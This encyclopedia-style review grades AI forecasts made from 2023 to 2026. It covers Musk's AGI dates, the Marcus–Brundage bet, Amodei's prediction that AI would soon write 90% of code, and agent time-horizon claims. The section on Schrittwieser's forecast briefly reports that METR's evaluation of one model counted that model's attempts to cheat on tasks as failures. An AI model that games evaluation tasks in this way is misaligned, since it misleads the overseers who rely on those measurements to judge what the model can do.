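# AI forecasts from 2023 to 2026 that proved too aggressive

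## What counts as a forecast that was too aggressive

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, or how much people will rely on them, and by when. Researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and social media users all make such forecasts, and public interest in them grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Many of the forecasts made since then included dates, and a good number of those dates had passed by the end of 2026.

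A forecast that was too aggressive, or an overprediction, is a forecast of more AI progress than happened, or of progress sooner than it happened. An underprediction is a forecast of less progress, or of later progress. The terms describe the direction of the error and don't imply that the forecaster was foolish. Someone who expected a development in 2025 that came in 2026 overpredicted, but was much closer than someone who expected it in 2040.

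### How a forecast is checked

Checking a forecast requires a claim, a deadline, a criterion fixed beforehand for deciding whether the claim came true, and a resolution, which is the ruling under that criterion. A clear example is a 2025 forecast by a user of the social network X: "75% on humanity's last exam by the end of the year." Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from specialists in many fields. The best score was 37.2%, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such claims, marked the forecast false.

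Few forecasts are easy to judge, mostly because the result depends on how the criterion is worded. In July 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. But Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), a question on a public forecasting site, covers only open-source AI, and neither company had released its system for others to run. The 2025 results do not count under that wording, and the site's estimate has stood at 28 August 2026. A forecast of "AI gold by 2025" could be judged correct or too aggressive, depending on whether the system had to be open source.

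"AGI", artificial general intelligence, is even more ambiguous. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, which he defined as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof-checking program as well as he does. Most people who use the word mean something much broader. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament that included "superforecasters", people with proven records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that their median (middle) forecast for when a system would pass four set tests, including a two-hour conversation with a judge trying to unmask it, was 2060. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked about AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, and the superforecasters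 gave that a 13% chance by 2070. Some of the gap may be inconsistency, which Hadshar also notes, but much of it seems to come from the different definitions. On another tournament question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the five AI specialists who answered gave it 9%.

### Short, late, or still to come

For a numerical forecast, the signed error is the outcome minus the forecast. If a forecaster expects a score of 60% and the outcome is 72%, the signed error is +12 points, an underprediction. The Humanity's Last Exam forecast has a signed error of −37.8 points, an overprediction. For dates and costs, a forecast that was too aggressive has a positive error instead. A product due in 2025 that ships in 2027 has an error of +2 years, but "two years late" is clearer than a signed error.

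Forecasts of events are harder to judge, because at the deadline no one can tell whether an event will come late or never. Another X user expected that by the third quarter of 2025 anyone could download a model as good as OpenAI's o3 and run it at a useful speed in a stated amount of memory. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores in the fourth quarter, and the review's verdict was "False, but close". A third user predicted that the AI system Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. That was false at the deadline, and half of those jobs still had not gone by late 2026.

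The first forecaster expected the right developments but was a little off on the pace, while the second may have misunderstood what a capable system still needs before it can do a job. Any statement that a predicted event has not happened is true only as of its date, and in this field it can become outdated within months.

Probability forecasts have to be judged as a group. If someone gives an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, that alone is not an error, because such events should fail two times in five. But if a person's 60% events happen only a quarter of the time, that person is overpredicting. When predicting a number, careful forecasters spread their probability over a range of values, and the useful check is whether the result fell inside that range or far out in one tail.

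### Being able to do a thing, and the thing being done

A capability forecast is about what an AI system can do when someone tests it. A deployment forecast is about how widely people use it, buy it or rely on it, or what changes as a result. For example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives 2028 as his median date for AI that can do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. That is a capability forecast, which could be tested on one firm's paperwork. A forecast that a fifth of small firms will use such a system for their taxes by 2028 would be a deployment forecast, because it also depends on price, habit and who pays the penalty when a return is wrong. The capability forecast could be right even if the deployment forecast is years too early.

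The system in Patel's example would be an agent, an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out a task with many steps. Patel has also said that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but more useful as fast as people with long timelines expect. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found that the results of a 2025 forecasting survey largely fit his remark, with revenue as a possible exception.

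Four measures come up again and again in these disputes:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. OSWorld, for instance, has 361 computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document. Benchmark tasks tend to be cleaner than real work, with quick feedback and one thing to do at a time, so a high score is evidence of capability and only weak evidence of usefulness.
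- A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on two-hour human jobs, and may itself take minutes.
- Uplift is how much faster or better people do a task with AI than without it. If a job takes ten hours without AI and eight with it, the saving is a fifth. Uplift can also be negative.
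- Run rate is current revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $1 billion in December has a run rate of $12 billion, whatever it earned from January to November. Anyone who sets a forecast of one against the outcome of the other will find a miss that is not there.

### Why people speak of an era of underprediction

Until recently, the usual complaint about AI forecasts was that they were too timid. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, states that "AI capabilities have consistently surprised experts for over a decade." Much of the evidence for this view comes from two cases, and both hold up, with some qualifications, when checked against their sources.

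The earlier case began in August 2021, when the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems with free-form answers, on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, a signed error of +37.6 points. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that too aggressive.

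Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, also checked the spread of the forecasts and found that the 50.3% result lay in the far tail. So did the result on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, where the forecasters expected 57.1% and systems reached about 68%. Progress on a video recognition benchmark was somewhat faster than forecast. Progress was somewhat slower than forecast on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers withstand pictures altered to fool them, so one of the four forecasts was a little too aggressive even in this prominent example of underprediction.

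Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which excuses some of the miss but not all of it. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, thought it 90% likely that the mid-2022 MATH result of 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no such limit, and the mid-2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. A reader of Steinhardt's post made a better criticism of the forecasts, which was that hardly anyone had tried MATH by mid-2021, so a low score was poor evidence of difficulty. Scores on Lambada, an older language benchmark, had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication.

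The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google happened to publish on the day of the deadline. The best score before it was about 7%, so if the deadline had fallen one day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been slightly too high. The forecasters still missed a real jump, but judging a forecast by the score on one date can get even the direction of its error wrong.

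By the next deadline the picture was more mixed. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports a MATH score of 69.6% for June 2023, inside the range that Hypermind's forecasters had given. His own forecast had been slightly too high. MMLU again came out far above Hypermind's range, though the crowd on Metaculus had come close. (Later that summer GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH by writing and running code, but the rules for the forecast ruled out calculators.)

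The other case is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Its 169 participants made forecasts in four stages, alone and in teams, and were rewarded for accuracy and for good written reasons. They stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. One question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to the actual outcome, gold-level performance by July 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. People who took AI seriously also gave low probabilities. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records estimates of about 8% and 16% for gold by 2025 from the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, respectively.

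The result is solid. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced it for Google DeepMind on 21 July 2025 in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, and TweakTown's *Google's Gemini Deep Think AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad* reports that the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of 35 out of 42. About 8% of human contestants win gold. OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier, and Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. Some mathematicians were unenthusiastic, and Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports the objection that models reasoning in ordinary language can produce arguments that merely sound like proofs. That objection affects how much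 a gold medal shows about mathematical ability, but the forecast was still wrong.

One event that forecasters had put at 2.3% proves little alone, but superforecasters had also given low probabilities to the actual outcomes on three other benchmarks: 9.3% on MATH, 7.2% on MMLU and 20.1% on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. Across all four questions their average was 9.7%, against 24.6% for the domain experts. The four outcomes are not really independent, since the same wave of better language models affected them all. Still, the participants did not underestimate technological progress in general. Their median forecasts for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 were $4.50 a kilogram (superforecasters) and $3.50 (experts), but it actually cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times more carbon dioxide from the air than the machines actually captured.

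The record of AI forecasts before ChatGPT is less one-sided than its reputation suggests. A 2023 analysis from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, mentions a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The two famous cases are also narrow, since both involved questions about capability on tests with clear scores, answered by people who were rewarded for accuracy.

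Many of the forecasts that failed between 2023 and 2026 came from other kinds of people, and a lot of them were about deployment. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts about 2025 in its collection had overestimated AI, but warned of a selection effect, since people who expect a lot from the near future are more likely to make striking predictions about it. Underprediction has also continued. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that a January 2026 forecast of the 50% time horizon on software tasks already looked too conservative to the forecaster by early March. It is therefore unclear whether the misses of 2023 to 2026 show that the long run of underpredicting AI has ended.

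## Executives' dated claims about AGI and superhuman AI

AI company executives made some of the best-known AI forecasts of these years in interviews, on stage and in replies on social media. These forecasts had no agreed criteria for judging them, so anyone who checks one has to work out what it meant, and the speaker can dispute that interpretation. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, has repeatedly predicted when superhuman AI will arrive, and his date has changed over time.

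### Musk's dates

Musk once expected "full" AGI in 2029, but he brought the date forward by four years in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported the change on 9 April. Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. He reasoned that the stock of AI hardware was growing at least tenfold a year, perhaps every six to nine months, with software breakthroughs on top. He also guessed that the "sentient compute" of AI would exceed that of all humans in five years. Morris paraphrased this as AI smarter than every human on earth, which may not be what Musk meant.

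In May 2024 Logan Kilpatrick, a product head at Google, asked Musk when AGI would arrive. Musk replied "Next year", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025), and did not define the term.

The deadline passed at the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rated a nearly identical Musk claim "Mostly false" and added that the uneven abilities of current systems make it hard to evaluate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard with no named author, lists the claim as "Missed". "Missed" seems the better verdict because Musk had said "any one human", and a system with large gaps that most adults don't have is not smarter than any one human in the ordinary sense. However, both graders were self-appointed, and Musk never agreed to either one's reading of his claim.

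By then he had moved on to new dates. During 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive "next year for sure". Late that year he told xAI's staff that the company could reach AGI within a couple of years and maybe in 2026, according to a Business Insider report cited by Gizmodo. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 he gave the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. On 31 August 2026, in a reply to Guillermo Rauch, head of the web software company Vercel, he wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level, except for work that involves "shaping atoms".

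The Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* attaches a list of nine fields, including legal work, accounting and customer support, to Musk's claim. The list comes from a summary that circulated on X. Musk's post, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, names no fields, so judging his forecast on accounting in 2028 may mean judging a claim he didn't make.

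Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, argues that all Musk did was "quietly push back the date, from 2025 to 2027". The deadline did move by 24 months in the 29 months between the two statements. It was about 21 months away in April 2024 and 16 months away in August 2026. However, the newer claim leaves out physical work and replaces the hedges "my guess" and "probably" with "will be able to".

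At least one executive's forecast has moved earlier. In an interview published around the start of September 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that a year earlier he had not thought the world was on a short-term path to superintelligence, and "Now I think it may happen." Marcus finds this hard to reconcile with Altman's claim, thirteen months before the interview, that OpenAI's GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. Altman may have a higher bar for superintelligence than for PhD-level ability. Musk's predictions are therefore a poor guide to how executives in general forecast, and they are well known partly because they are so bold.

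### The bets

Marcus has twice offered Musk a $1 million bet, first in April 2024 and again over the claim of August 2026, and Musk has answered neither offer. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, an open letter written the day after the Tangen interview, Marcus reported that an investor, Damion Hankejh, had offered to raise the stake of the first bet to $10 million. The Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about the bet and got no reply.

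A few days later Marcus explained that he took Musk to mean AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do, so a single counterexample would win the bet for the sceptics. He listed eleven things that ordinary people do and that he doubted AI would manage by the end of 2025, including following the plot of a new film and writing an obituary without inventing facts. Seven of the eleven, such as babysitting and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, need a body or a vehicle, and Musk could fairly have replied that those don't test how smart a system is. Even without those seven, failing any one of the other four would have been enough for the sceptics to win.

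Musk's silence on Marcus's bet is weak evidence of what he believed, because a million dollars means little to him and Marcus's terms made the bet nearly unwinnable for anyone on Musk's side. Marcus suspects a financial motive, since Musk's missed projections have all erred in the direction that helps his share prices. Gizmodo makes a similar charge and notes that in the same late-2025 report Musk promoted xAI's access to $20 billion to $30 billion of funding a year. A financial motive could explain why Musk makes these forecasts, but it isn't evidence that he disbelieves them, since someone who sincerely expected superhuman AI within two years would also found an AI company and raise as much money as possible.

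Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024, also expected a great deal from AI by the end of 2027, though he had no AI product to sell. He made a bet with Marcus, and they set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If AI systems can perform eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If they can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91% (20,000 divided by 22,000).

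The ten tasks are:

1. Watch a new film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its plot, characters and motives.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries to the standard of the New York Times, without made-up facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
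5. Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make Nobel-level, paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries, on the same condition.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

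These terms are much better than any Musk has offered. The two men choose the judges together, and the judges can take months to decide. They may count a task as feasible even if no company has attempted it, provided it would take roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Ten separate specialist systems would not count, although some tailoring is allowed. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the tenth task, the bettors specified that the system must convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, all based on mathematics that is already in the formal libraries or takes little further reading to reach. The judges will still have to rely on taste to decide what is "Pulitzer-caliber."

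Six of the tasks require abilities that ordinary adults or experts have, and the last four require work at the limits of human ability. Brundage needs at least two of those four to reach eight. Even if the proof conversion succeeds, AI must also produce a prize-worthy book, a prize-worthy screenplay or a Nobel-level discovery with almost no human help. Confidence of 91% is high for such a demanding result. In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Forecasters on the site did, though, give a 99% chance to AI reading a novel and reliably answering questions about it before 2030, and 90% to the proof conversion.

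Marcus, one of the bettors, wrote in September 2026 that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero", but he didn't go through the tasks one by one. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, AI could perhaps already pass the reading task at the end of 2025, and nothing since suggests that systems have become worse at it. A count of one or two might arguably be fairer than zero. Either way, with about a year left, Brundage's forecast looks too aggressive, though the judges have not yet had to rule.

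### Claims due around the end of 2026

Several other claims from 2025 have deadlines around now, and some are much easier to judge than others. *2025 in AI predictions* records the wording of each.

Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, said that for any job a person can do on the other side of a screen, AI would probably be able to do it "better, faster, and cheaper by next year". This is a forecast about capability, and one screen job that still needs a person would make it false. The closest test comes from a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, which gave leading AI agents real assignments from working professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that the agents completed about one in four. Yiyou Sun, a core author of the benchmark, said his team built it to check predictions that agents would surpass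 humans in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. The result dates from July, and agents have probably improved since, but a rise from a quarter of tasks to all jobs in five months would be extraordinary. Mostaque's claim is almost certainly too aggressive, even allowing for his "probably".

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, said of AI that can act over "infinitely long time horizons" that "we basically have that by the end of next year." This forecast can't be judged right or wrong. No test runs forever, so the literal claim can't be confirmed, and because he said "basically," almost any long-running agent might satisfy it.

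Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour working days by mid-2026. On 26 June 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures the length of task AI systems can complete, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 11.3 hours if its attempts to cheat count as failures, and far higher if they don't. The forecast therefore held even on the lower estimate.

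Schrittwieser's forecast held, with two reservations. METR did not consider any of its figures for the model robust. The forecast also names no success rate, so a critic could say that a model that fails half of its day-long tasks can't really work a full day. The forecast was too aggressive if it meant that models would reliably work eight-hour days, but if anything a little cautious if it referred to METR's measure at a 50% success rate.

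In recommendations to the White House in March 2025, Anthropic said it expected that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It defined these as systems that would match or outdo Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason on their own through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, and interact with the physical world.

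This claim is more precise than most of its kind, and it is still open in December 2026, since "early 2027" could stretch for some months. The Berkeley result counts against the second part. The first part is harder to meet, although "most" would allow a system to be hopeless in a few disciplines and still qualify. It is unclear who other than Anthropic would judge whether it had been met. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave a looser window in 2025, saying that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" was quite likely within two to three years. That window runs to 2028, so it will still be open if the earlier date passes.

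### Whether it has already arrived

In November 2026 the debate shifted from when superhuman AI would arrive to whether it already had. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs, which found every step valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

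On 22 November, two days after the announcement, Musk replied to commentator Liv Boeree's post about the proof. He said that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and speeds up technological change. He did not say in the post which model he meant or give evidence (El Cronista, 2026).

If Musk is right, his April 2024 forecast, which many people laughed at, was only about eleven months too early, and his 2025 forecast of "next year for sure" was correct. But in August, only twelve weeks before his November claim, he had said that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. In 2025 he used "superintelligence" to mean AI smarter than any human at anything, which includes everything digital. Either his August forecast was more than a year too cautious, or he meant something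 less by "superintelligence" in November than he had in 2025.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered the same day. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) gives his reply in full. LeCun called current AI "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He pointed out that there is still no "level-5 autonomous driving" (a car that can drive itself in all conditions), although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

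One user objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, and another that self-driving cars with superhuman skill already carry paying customers. A more serious problem is that all of LeCun's examples are physical. They count against "smarter than any human at anything" but not against Musk's August claim, which excluded anything that requires "shaping atoms". Evidence against that claim has to come from work done on a screen, and the Berkeley agents provide some.

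In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that it isn't AGI, because a gifted mathematician had to guide the work for months. He also doubts that the method will carry over to other fields. Claude could rely on software that checks each step of a proof, and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing like these. He compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 led to little beyond chess.

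The first point is strong and bears directly on the ninth task in his bet, which allows little or no human involvement. The comparison with Deep Blue is harder to accept. Deep Blue was a chess machine, while Claude is a general model that people also use to write letters and software, so its ability in mathematics is at least some evidence about its other abilities. The real disagreement is over how strong that evidence is. Understanding AI leaves open the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

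Eliezer Yudkowsky took the opposite view from Marcus, writing that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". If so, it was one of the few markers in this dispute that anyone fixed beforehand. But a marker of danger does not define superintelligence, and Nick Bostrom's well-known use of the problem, in a 2014 book, was a thought experiment about an AI that turns the solar system into computers to solve it.

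Others in the field also expect superintelligence soon. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, published an essay titled "Superintelligence is coming" on 22 November. He thinks models now lack knowledge of particular fields and ways of working rather than intelligence, according to CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol*. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said in October 2026 that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, NDTV reported. He added that some models were already superhuman in specific fields but struggled with things people find easy.

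Defenders of the missed forecasts often make Turner's second point. It is true, but whether it excuses a forecast depends on the forecast's wording. It doesn't excuse Musk's "smarter than any human at anything" or Mostaque's "any job", because one exception makes a claim about everything false. It does help Anthropic, which said "most disciplines", and to a lesser degree Amodei, who said "almost all". It helps Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, most. In 2025 he thought it likely that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would emerge within a year, and by November 2026 that looked roughly right, though perhaps some months early, depending on how much of the credit goes to Alpöge.

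In 2025, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said his benchmark for AGI was a system that could invent its own conjectures about science, such as a new Riemann hypothesis, and "not just prove existing ones". He thought this was probably three to five years away, so the earliest date in his forecast is 2028.

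## Claims that AI would soon write most code

The best-known forecast about how much code AI would write has been hard to grade, although such forecasts look easier to check than those about superintelligence because a company can count the lines in its own codebase. On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it, according to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

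The deadlines were therefore 10 September 2025 and 10 March 2026. Amodei hedged the twelve-month claim with "may", so a miss there counts for less. He didn't say whose code he meant or what counts as code. He said programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. So he was not forecasting that 90% of programmers' work would disappear, although many people took him that way.

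The verdict depends on how one reads "the code":

| Reading | 90% by 10 September 2025? | Essentially all by 10 March 2026? | 90% by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | No, probably under half | Very unlikely | Possibly, but no one has measured it |
| Code merged at Anthropic | No, about half | No, 70–90% in January | Probably, since it was over 80% in May |
| Every line written at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Roughly | Close | Yes |
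| The work of software engineers | No | No | No |

"Merged" code is code that a team has accepted into the shared codebase from which it builds its products.

### All code everywhere

At the six-month deadline, there was no good measure of how much of the world's code AI was writing. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out* (2025) reported that Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, gave the forecast an F when asked about it. Claude estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. This is weak evidence, because it is a chatbot's summary of industry surveys. The founder of an AI start-up told the publication that 90% might be right for the parts of a website that users see, but the share was much lower for the systems behind them.

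*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) uses better data to estimate that AI wrote 29% of functions in the programming language Python in the United States. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions and ran it on more than 30 million commits (saved bundles of changes) by 170,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. The data cover only Python and probably predate the September deadline by some months, but even twice the 29% share would be far short of 90%.

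Company figures were in the same range. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* (2025) checked the forecast at six months and cited more than 25% at Google and 20% to 30% at Microsoft. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Google's covers new code, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was describing the code "inside of our repos", which includes years of older work. He also said "written by software", which could include tools that existed long before chatbots. A company could have AI write nearly all its new code and still have a low share by Nadella's measure.

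Google is the most useful comparison because it has repeatedly reported the share of its new code generated by AI: over 25% in October 2024, 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Its share was therefore about 40 points below Amodei's forecast of 90% at the deadline, and still 15 points below it seven months later.

Amodei was wrong about the date, but one of his critics seems to have underestimated how far the share of code written by AI would rise. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reports that Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, rejected the forecast the day after Amodei made it and expected "more like 20-30%". Krishna gave no date, so his forecast is harder to grade. But judged against Google's share, it was already too low by the fall of 2025, and by April 2026 it was 45 to 55 points too low.

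Some sceptics had softened by the twelve-month deadline. On 13 March 2026, the technology writer John Gruber returned to the forecast in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026). He had expected to laugh at it, but he thought AI might well be writing 90% or more of the lines produced that day. He offered no data, but reasoned that people were using AI to create programs nobody would otherwise have written, so the human share could shrink even if people typed as much as ever.

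Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) notes that GitHub received roughly one billion commits in all of 2025, or about 19 million a week, and 275 million a week by mid-2026. If people were still making 19 million commits a week by hand in mid-2026, those would be only 7% of the total, and AI might have passed 90% on GitHub about nine months after Amodei's deadline. This estimate is rough because commits vary enormously in size, some of the growth may come from simple automated accounts, and a lot of commercial code is never on GitHub. It does suggest that the forecast for all code was early by months rather than by many years.

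### Code at Anthropic

Read more charitably, the claim applies only to Anthropic, and Amodei has defended it on that basis. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In October, on stage with Salesforce head Marc Benioff, he said that some people thought his prediction had been wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several of its customers. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

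Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), published about seven months after the original forecast, disputes that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code. Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, estimated that Claude wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams and "more like 50%" across the company. The company-wide share would be closer to 90% if it included every useful script that was run once and thrown away, but few people would understand "the code" that way. The analysis rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, so outsiders can't check the 50% figure.

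Redwood Research objected less to the miss than to Amodei's refusal to admit it. The analysis assumed that "three to six months" meant about a 65% chance within six months, and estimated that 9 to 15 months was more realistic. It also estimated that this forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning it would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability. That is a modest advantage on a single question, and a miss of this size is not a scandal. But Amodei had an incentive to say that the forecast had come true, and journalists repeated "absolutely true" without the qualification that followed.

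Later figures from Anthropic support Redwood's distinction between merged code and all code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads the company's programming agent Claude Code, had not written any code by hand for more than two months. Cherny said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code in the rest of Anthropic, but a company spokesperson told Nolan that the figure was between 70% and 90%.

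Four months later, in May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. Cherny was probably counting something different, because otherwise Claude's share would have fallen by up to 20 points while the models improved. Anthropic explains that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure counts only lines merged to production that it can trace to Claude. The tracing system misses some of Claude's lines, and other programs generated some of the rest, so people typed less than 20% of the merged code. Anthropic hasn't said how much less. Cherny may have meant that hardly anyone he works with still types code, which could be true even if the official figure is right.

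If Claude's untraced lines add several percentage points to its share of Anthropic's merged code, that share probably reached 90% around the spring or summer of 2026, 8 to 12 months after the September 2025 deadline. That timing would fall near the end of Redwood's 9-to-15-month range or slightly beyond it.

Amodei usually attributes slow uptake to diffusion, the time that organisations need to adopt a tool. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that a large company has to get approval from its lawyers, change its security permissions and rewrite old software before its programmers can use Claude Code freely. Patel replied that diffusion is "cope", an excuse for what models can't yet do. Patel's explanation seems to fit the September 2025 miss better, at least inside Anthropic, which makes the tool and had few of those obstacles.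 Anthropic dates the steepest rise in its code output to 2026, when models began to work on their own for longer.

### Lines, and what Meta's chief expected

In the same interview Amodei restated his forecast as "90% of the lines of code", said this had happened "at least at some places", and called it "a very weak criterion". By that measure, and counting throwaway scripts, the forecast was roughly right at Anthropic by the end of 2025. But he added "lines" eleven months after the speech, and this version of the forecast is much less interesting because AI produces lines of code very easily.

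Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a more cautious forecast. In April 2025 he guessed that AI would write most of the code for Meta's AI work within 12 to 18 months, or between April and October 2026. Google reported in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code, and Anthropic reported in May that AI wrote more than 80% of its merged code. Meta's AI teams do similar work, so his guess was probably right, although this is an inference from other companies' figures and not from a count at Meta.

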